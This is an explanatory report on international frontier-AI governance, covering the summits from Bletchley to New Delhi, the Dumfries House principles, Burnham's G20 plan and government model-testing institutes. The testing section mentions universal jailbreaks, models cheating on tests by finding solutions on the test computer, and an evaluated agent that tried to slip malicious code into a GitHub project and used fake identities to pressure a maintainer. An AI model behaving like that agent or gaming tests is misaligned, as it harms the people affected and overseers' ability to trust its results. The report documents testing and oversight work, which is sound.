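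On 2 November a smaller group discussed who should test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral was the only listed company from an EU country.

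The participants supported testing models before and after release. Governments would take part, especially where a model might threaten national security, public safety or society. They also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results with one another where relevant, and work towards common standards in due course. Until then companies had mostly tested their own models, and the declaration had not given governments this role.

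However, Britain published it only as a statement by the chair, which records what participants recognised in a session, so neither the governments nor the companies signed a contract. No company promised to give access for a fixed period before release, or to hold back a model if a government's testers found something alarming. France and Germany could therefore support the statement on 2 November and still ask for codes of conduct without initial sanctions in the joint paper 16 days later.

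A voluntary plan like this is most likely to fail when a company would rather not cooperate, which is also when it would be most useful. In September 2026, Reuters noted reports that Anthropic, one of the companies on the 2023 list, had withheld its latest model from the British testing institute. The reports raised concern that the cooperative approach might not be enough, according to *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* in The Business Times.

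### The companies' safety policies

Before the summit, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so. On 27 October the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to what such policies could contain. It listed nine practices, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting their parameters from theft, giving outsiders a way to report weaknesses, and helping people recognise AI-generated material.

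The most ambitious of the nine was "responsible capability scaling". A developer that follows it decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing precautions. One such ability might be giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The developer then tests the model for signs of these abilities, both during development and at the end. If the model comes close, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before going further, and must pause if it cannot. The developer decides in advance because it will find it hard to judge calmly whether a model is safe enough once it has spent a fortune on it and rivals are about to release theirs.

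The request took little effort from Britain and let outsiders compare the companies' policies with each other and with the government's list. But each company chose its own limits and judged whether it had reached them. The participants at Bletchley knew this. In the UK government's record of the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs described company policies as a baseline and said governments still needed to set standards and regulate. Sunak's government published that conclusion but declined to act on the need for standards and regulation.

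### Bengio's scientific report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, as the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.

The obvious model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to which von der Leyen had compared her own proposal in September, but the two bodies work differently. Governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the result. Bengio's writing team had the final say over its text, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD could only comment. This made the work faster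 and protected it from diplomatic bargaining, but it meant that no government had committed itself to the findings.

An interim version came out in May 2024. The full *International AI Safety Report*, with about 100 contributors, followed in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. The report summarised the evidence on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, noted where experts disagreed, and made no policy recommendations. It is probably the most lasting result of Bletchley, because it kept to the original subject after the summits had moved on to others. It also filled some of the gaps in evidence that the British discussion paper had described.

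### Criticisms and replies

Many critics thought the summit focused on the wrong harms. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and digital rights groups, published an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". They complained that the organisers had shut out workers and communities already affected by AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a narrow focus would mean ignoring overwhelming evidence that existing systems could cause harm and in many cases already did. Harris made a similar case in her London speech.

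The government could reply that other bodies were already dealing with bias and privacy, while nobody had convened governments to discuss models that might escape human control or help people make weapons. It could also point out that the signatories had noted risks beyond the frontier, including bias and privacy, and that one of the first day's roundtables covered the effects of frontier AI on society, but this is a weaker reply because noting a risk commits nobody to anything. The complaint about who attended is harder to answer, because the choice of frontier risk does not explain why companies had a place in the session on testing while the critics' organisations mostly had to comment from outside.

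Others objected that the summit produced no binding duty. In Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published a week earlier, experts did not expect either the summit or Britain's planned institute to produce a new international regulatory framework, but thought both could be important first steps. That is a fair standard for two days of talks among governments that mostly had no domestic law on the subject, and it makes the summit's value depend on what followed.

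The American government also drew much of the attention. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, and on the opening day of the summit his administration announced an AI safety institute of its own. The order placed duties on American developers, which Britain could not do, so the United States could seem to have contributed more policy than the summit's host.

This criticism is less damaging than it looks. If Britain's aim was to get other governments to act on frontier AI, American action in the same week was close to what it wanted. The date may even have helped, because officials had a reason to finish their announcements by 1 November, when the world's press would be writing about AI safety. The timing does not prove this, however, and the White House had been preparing the order for months. Business MK's *AI Safety Summit* reported that Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the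 House of Commons science committee, thought the summit had been a success and had demonstrated Britain's power to convene.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly held the next meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024, with leaders taking part by video and ministers meeting in Seoul. It produced the most specific promises of the series, although the UK government had described it in advance as a "mini virtual summit". By then several countries had followed Britain and the United States in setting up testing institutes, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU agreed that such institutes should work together.

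Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the large American developers, Mistral, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and Zhipu AI from Beijing. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, explaining at what level a severe risk would become intolerable, how the company would tell whether a model was near that level, and what it would do then. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring the risk back below their own limits.

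The commitments went well beyond Britain's 2023 request, which had asked six companies to describe what they did. Now 16 companies had accepted a common structure, a deadline and a condition under which they would stop. About a dozen had published frameworks by around the time of the Paris summit. The commitments still carried no penalty, and each company set its own limit, so a lenient framework met the commitments as well as a strict one. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join that statement.

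The hosts had also begun to widen the subject. They called the event the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "safety", and the leaders treated innovation and inclusiveness as goals equal to safety.

### Paris, February 2025

France held its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, a few months later than planned, with India as co-chair. Macron's government named it the AI Action Summit and organised it around AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, with safety reduced to one part of trust. Macron also announced 109 billion euros of mostly private investment in AI in France. Investment was closer than safety to what his ministers had been asking for since 2023.

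About 60 countries, including France, Germany, China and India, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A British government spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

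Officially, Britain objected that the French text said too little, while the United States objected that governments were trying to do too much. Some observers suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay on good terms with the new Trump administration. Its official explanation was at least consistent with its policy at the time. A few days later the government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. But by refusing to sign, Britain put itself outside the consensus at the third meeting of a series it had started. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because it had not dealt seriously enough with the risks of rapid progress. This was almost the opposite of the complaint about Bletchley.

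### New Delhi, February 2026

India's meeting, the AI Impact Summit, ran for most of a week in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers concentrated on access to computing power, skills, public services and the use of AI in economic development. More than 80 countries endorsed the voluntary final declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China, but the American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright. Developers promised to share information about how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but these promises had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

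The number of supporting governments had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but they agreed on less about frontier risk. This was partly because each host sets the subject of its own summit, and nothing the signatories agreed in 2023 tied later hosts to frontier safety. Most of the countries that joined had no frontier developers, so their governments had more reason to worry about getting access to the technology than about overseeing its makers, much as Wu had suggested when he spoke of equal rights. The change of president in Washington also contributed. A broad meeting on development can be valuable, but it could not do the work described in the five objectives of 2023, and governments that still wanted to negotiate about frontier risk needed another place to do it.

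### The Dumfries House principles

Britain tried again in 2026, first through King Charles III, who had called for international coordination on AI in a video message to the Bletchley summit. In September he invited leading figures from the industry to Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland, to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that arranges private discussions between American and European leaders, then ran confidential talks on the text. It published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, when the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

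Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had worked on the ten principles, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). Some are very general, such as that AI is an essential engine of human progress, or that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. In the principles that bear on frontier models, the participants agreed that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that power must not go unchecked, that humans must remain responsible where the stakes are highest, and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The Associated Press reported that they also want developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", a phrase the signatories at Bletchley had avoided.

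The passage on absolute limits covers biological weapons, AI systems that copy themselves autonomously and attacks on critical systems, according to Infobae, which cites a report in *The Guardian*. The participants, including some of the companies concerned, accepted that such limits would need international agreement and not just the companies' own promises. They also accepted that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable.

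But the principles include no way to hold anyone to account. The Ditchley Foundation said it was not trying to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). In Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions of value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the loss of control over AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks had shown that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. He said governments should listen to the developers' own warnings instead of offering them tax breaks and data centres.

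Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that companies come when Britain invites them because of the glamour of the palace and because Britain is an early pioneer of AI that is not competing with the United States and China. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) offers another reason, arguing that the AI Security Institute gives the country a standing that money cannot buy. For an agreement about testing, the institute matters more than either of Rogoyski's reasons, because a host with its own testers can say what a proposed rule would involve and whether a developer is meeting it.

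### Burnham's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July 2026, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards to provide transparency and access and to make development safe, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He offered Britain as an honest broker. He cited the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent, saying that small G20 working groups had drawn up principles for each country to put into practice (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026).

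On 30 November he gave a parliamentary committee more detail. He hopes that leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants it to contain:

- People can control AI systems, notice when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
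- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham worried most that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The plan is more specific than the 2023 Bletchley Declaration about what developers should do, and independent checking would go further than the declaration's encouragement. But Burnham has not said whether the compact would be binding or what would happen to a company that refused to be checked.

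The comparison with 2008 also has a weakness, because by then the damage was plain and governments were looking for a common response. Burnham is asking them to act before the worst harm has happened, on the advice of an institute that describes itself as highly uncertain. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has also shown little interest. President Trump wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States was not part of the declaration G20 members adopted in Johannesburg in 2025, which linked AI to inclusive development.

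Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against a loss of control, but needs the United States and China to join. Burnham's alternative is to begin with countries that are already willing. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help such middle powers cooperate, since more of them were beginning to see the need. They could share testers and agree on common standards, and a company that wants to sell in all their markets might find it easier to comply. To inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing, they would still need its consent or its government's help.

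Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays a Politico account in which people close to the British government described a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek technical standards that the companies could largely police themselves, many of which were already under discussion. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. According to the same account, Burnham and his staff were still working on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them. One Labour MP said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20, and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work.

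Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. But the Miami summit is not expected to have a separate session on AI. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator who helped prepare the Bletchley summit, expects detailed talks only in 2027. In his experience, officials use their first meetings and the one in March to settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree.

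## Government testing of advanced AI models

Britain began to build a team of testers in the spring of 2023, before Sunak announced the Bletchley summit, and this is why Burnham can offer other governments the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The United States set up a testing institute that November, France in 2025 and Germany in 2026. The staff of these bodies try to find out what a model can do, ideally before the public can use it, but they do not write rules.

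### How a state tests a model

Before a model is released, only its developer has it, and in both Britain and the United States the developer decides whether to share it with testers. Usually the company keeps the parameters on its own servers and gives testers an account through which they can send the model instructions. Testers also like to have a version with some of the safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they learn that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could answer without it. Somebody else may later find a way round the safeguard.

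Testers also need time. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside customers receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A month may be enough to run existing tests, but it is short if a model has abilities that nobody has designed a test for yet.

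Testers next choose the tasks. They cannot ask a model to attack a real power station, so they look for harmless tasks that require the same skills. The American testing centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test tasks, through a partnership with the centre. It should help government agencies judge a model's chemical risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The choice of tasks limits what a government can discover. Chemistry questions will not show whether a model would resist human control, a risk that also worried the signatories at Bletchley.

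Officials must also decide whether to publish the test tasks. Companies may end up training their next models on published answers, which would make a high score less meaningful, but outsiders cannot check whether secret tasks measure the right thing. Trump's order relies on classified tests of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the standards.

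To run a test, staff connect the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser, give it a goal and record what it does. The British institute wrote a free program for this, Inspect. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. A model does not behave identically every time, so the testers repeat each task. They also have to help the model do its best, because a low score may only reflect poor tools or too little time. A high score can also mislead, because the model may have found the solution on the test computer instead of working it out. The American centre has published research on this kind of cheating.

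Some testers instead attack the safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer almost any question it should refuse. In December 2025 the British institute reported that its staff had got past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

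Tests can themselves cause harm. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the British institute was evaluating them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. Staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The institute found the problem itself, disclosed it and set out to change its testing practices. Seven months earlier, it had reported that no model it tested had behaved harmfully of its own accord.

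After testing a model, the testers report to the developer, who can then fix weaknesses before release. The public usually learns of the findings, if at all, from the system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model and its tests. In the summer of 2026, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Wählisch points out that a company can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded, or whether the testers thought the response adequate.

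No rule requires either government to act on a bad test result. Neither the British institute nor the American centre can order a company to strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model again, though the wider American government can act forcefully. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes the centre, used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. The centre's staff seem to have tested the model a few days beforehand, but Transformer found that their evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

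### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best-known government test so far was of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations because it could carry out cyberattacks. The British institute had early access to the model and published its results in April 2026.

The testers had built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. The model had to work out how to carry it out on its own. Most steps depended on earlier ones. For example, an attacker might have to obtain a password before entering the next machine.

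Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, completing all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

A chain of this length is more demanding than a list of separate questions. Suppose that every step were equally hard and that success at one had no effect on the next. The chance of finishing would then be the chance of completing a single step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

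0.90³² ≈ 0.03

0.963³² ≈ 0.30

A model that completed each step of an attack 90 percent of the time would finish about 3 attempts in 100. At just over 96 percent, it would finish 30 in 100. The real steps differ in difficulty, so these numbers are only an illustration, but a modest improvement in a model can turn an attack that almost never works into one that often does. Governments that wait for a model to succeed before they prepare may have very little warning.

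Ten attempts are a small sample, so 3 successes are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an underlying success rate of about 11 to 60 percent. Even a low rate is only limited reassurance if an attacker can try again. At 30 percent, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

In a real company, however, a failed attempt might alert somebody. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The institute did show that the model could take over a weakly defended network by itself. A government can use that finding, for instance, to decide how urgently hospitals and local councils should repair their systems.

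### Britain's taskforce and institute

Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. At first ministers talked as much about helping Britain to build and adopt such models as about their dangers. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. He had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April calling for companies to slow the race towards AI more capable than people. Under him the taskforce concentrated on safety research and testing.

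On 2 November, at the end of the Bletchley summit, the British government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that seven leading developers had committed to let the institute test their next models before release, and that its researchers would have priority access to some of the country's most powerful computers. The summit's statement on testing also supported such tests, but only on a voluntary basis.

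CSIS expected the institute to share its work publicly. It has done so in part, through Inspect and reports such as the one on Mythos Preview. But staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a Bloomberg column in the Indian newspaper Mint. Companies would be unlikely to show them unreleased products without such agreements.

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Mint, it received £240 million that year, has an annual budget of about £66 million, and is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join.

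The institute also has influence within the British government that the law doesn't give it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. If its testers find that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks, officials can at least protect the hospitals, whatever the developer does about the model.

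### The American institute and its successors

Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in her London speech on 1 November 2023, one day before Britain launched its own. The US institute became part of NIST, and CSIS describes its original job as turning NIST's voluntary framework into practical evaluation methods and technical guidance that federal agencies could use in their rules. The British institute was meant to focus more on research into new models.

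In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and act as industry's main contact in the government for testing (NIST, 2025). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Wählisch cites the 2025 change as evidence that a new government can redirect a testing body without abolishing it. The centre is now responsible both for finding out whether American AI is dangerous and for guarding it against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

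The centre still tests unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Transformer reports that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting head of the centre since then. Barring former employees of AI companies would be a defensible way to prevent conflicts of interest, but it would exclude many of the people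 who know most about testing frontier models, since they have often worked for a frontier developer, as many of the British staff have.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders would find it hard to tell who is right, because the centre has published less of its work.

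In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News reports that Congress began asking about this in August. The ban does not seem to have covered everything. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and the centre has since issued guidance on handling incidents in training and evaluation. The unpublished assessments are probably mainly of American models, which matter most for oversight of the frontier.

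Congress has been more willing than the White House to strengthen the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, twice what it received in fiscal 2026. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The bill would protect the centre from sudden abolition but would not require developers to act on its findings.

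### France and Germany

France created its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA) at the end of January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The government brought together four existing bodies rather than setting up a new organisation with its own building and staff. The four are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat coordinates the work with the economy ministry. This arrangement let France start quickly and use people who already knew how to test software. But staff who answer to four organisations may find it harder to build the close relations with developers that the British institute has.

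Germany took longer still. It had accepted at Bletchley that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it supported a statement in favour of AI safety institutes. But its National Security Council decided to establish one only on 8 June 2026, two and a half years after Bletchley. By then, a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos to attack the country's financial system had brought the subject wider attention. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, the council's decision seems to refer mainly to the cyber risks of advanced models.

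The institute began without its own premises or legal form. A small core team at the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) works on security, and another at the Federal Network Agency works on safety. A ministry spokesperson said the core team was already working in early August, and the formal announcement followed on 31 August. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken have asked to host the permanent institute.

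Pralle and colleagues find growing agreement in Germany that the institute should not regulate. Interest groups argue that it should be clearly separate from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, because developers will cooperate more willingly with scientists who cannot punish them. This argument has some merit, but Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action once the testers have found a serious threat, and when officials should tell the public. He warns that without a fixed procedure, the institute could do impressive research that has no effect.

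There is also disagreement about what the new German institute should study. Bitkom, the industry association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological independence. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment and healthcare as well. Harris argued for a similarly broad definition of safety in 2023. The narrower task is more realistic for a new institute with few staff, since other authorities already deal with privacy and discrimination, and hardly anybody in Germany tests unreleased models.

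The table compares the four bodies as of late 2026. The American budget is the amount Congress provided, while the British figures come from press reports.

| | Start | Annual budget | Technical staff | Access to models | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce in April 2023, institute in November 2023 | About £66 million | More than 100 | Voluntary, often before release | None |
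| United States | Announced in November 2023 | $10 million, plus a loan | Total staff less than a third of Britain's | Voluntary agreements, often before release | None of its own, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports |
| France | January 2025 | Uses the resources of its four members | Come from the four members | By agreement | None of its own. The EU enforces the AI Act |
| Germany | Decision in June 2026, core at work by August | Permanent funding not settled | Starts with staff of two agencies | By agreement, still to be built up | None planned. Other authorities enforce the AI Act |

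Britain spends far more than the United States on testing frontier models, although most of the developers are in the United States and Britain needs their consent to test. ABC News puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American centre's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ because ABC News counts only the American centre's yearly $10 million, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre can spend over two years. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

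France and Germany have institutions that can test advanced AI models, but they do less testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report of November 2026, found a similar gap in most of the 24 countries it assessed from public information, which were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or in checking whether developers comply.

### How well voluntary access has worked

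Developers have given the British institute access to some of the most important models of the past three years, though no law required it. These include Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested before the model's release in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology ministry's annual report, write that the institute's pre-release evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies also benefit, because they receive free advice from skilled attackers who do not sell a competing product and can mention the tests to their customers.

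A legal duty might have produced less cooperation. Parliament would have needed to define which models it covered in 2023, when officials were still learning how to test them, and a company under compulsion might have handed over the minimum. Engineers who trust the testers can explain how the safeguards work and provide a version of the model without them. Jailbreaking has become harder, which is consistent with this cooperation making models safer but does not prove it, because companies also employ their own testers and would have improved their safeguards anyway.

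In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but stressed that his staff could still test a range of models that represented large advances.

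Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted time to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

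The American reasoning has some force, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous if stolen, and each additional group of testers is another place from which it could leak. But Britain was being asked to wait for a review whose standards were not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the United States completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not published it on 10 September.

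The institute regained access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in October that it would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. He credited talks between ministers and technology executives at the king's recent summit, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

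Ministers solved the problem in less than three weeks, faster than any court case, and supporters of the voluntary system can cite that in its favour. However, the institute could have done nothing to prevent the interruption. It arose from a decision by the companies' government, not from a quarrel between the institute and a developer, and good relations with companies give little protection against such decisions.

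Dependence on goodwill may also affect what the testers will say. Wählisch notes that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to its next model. There is no public evidence that the British institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had.

The obvious remedy is a law, but the bill that could have included the necessary provisions never reached Parliament. A law might make testing a condition of offering a model to British customers. That would have covered GPT-6 Astra, but probably not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to organisations in the United States. It also could not settle what an American company should do if Britain required access and the US government forbade it.

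Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help train private testing firms and set standards for them, and that it do more research on topics such as identifying and tracing AI agents. The institute could do much of this without permission from Anthropic or the White House. But private testers would also need access to unreleased models, and the company that owns a model would still decide whether to grant it.

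## Oversight without new legislation in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments have obtained several things from developers by asking for them, including early access to unreleased models. On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after the heads of leading AI companies met officials at the White House, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

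The administration did not present the promises as a substitute for law. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that the administration was also preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), from the law firm DWT, explained that binding rules would take time and that the promises would provide some accountability in the meantime.

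### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to:

- test their models before release, with outside help, for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society
- share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments
- protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft, including theft by their own staff
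- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- carry out research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use advanced AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students and workers to benefit from it

The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so they did not apply if a company released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the wording for new signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. All the companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has passed none, so the commitments formally still apply.

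Some of the commitments called for outside scrutiny, but they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, according to the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

### What the companies could show for them

Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford later did some of this checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

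The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company was already doing before it signed.

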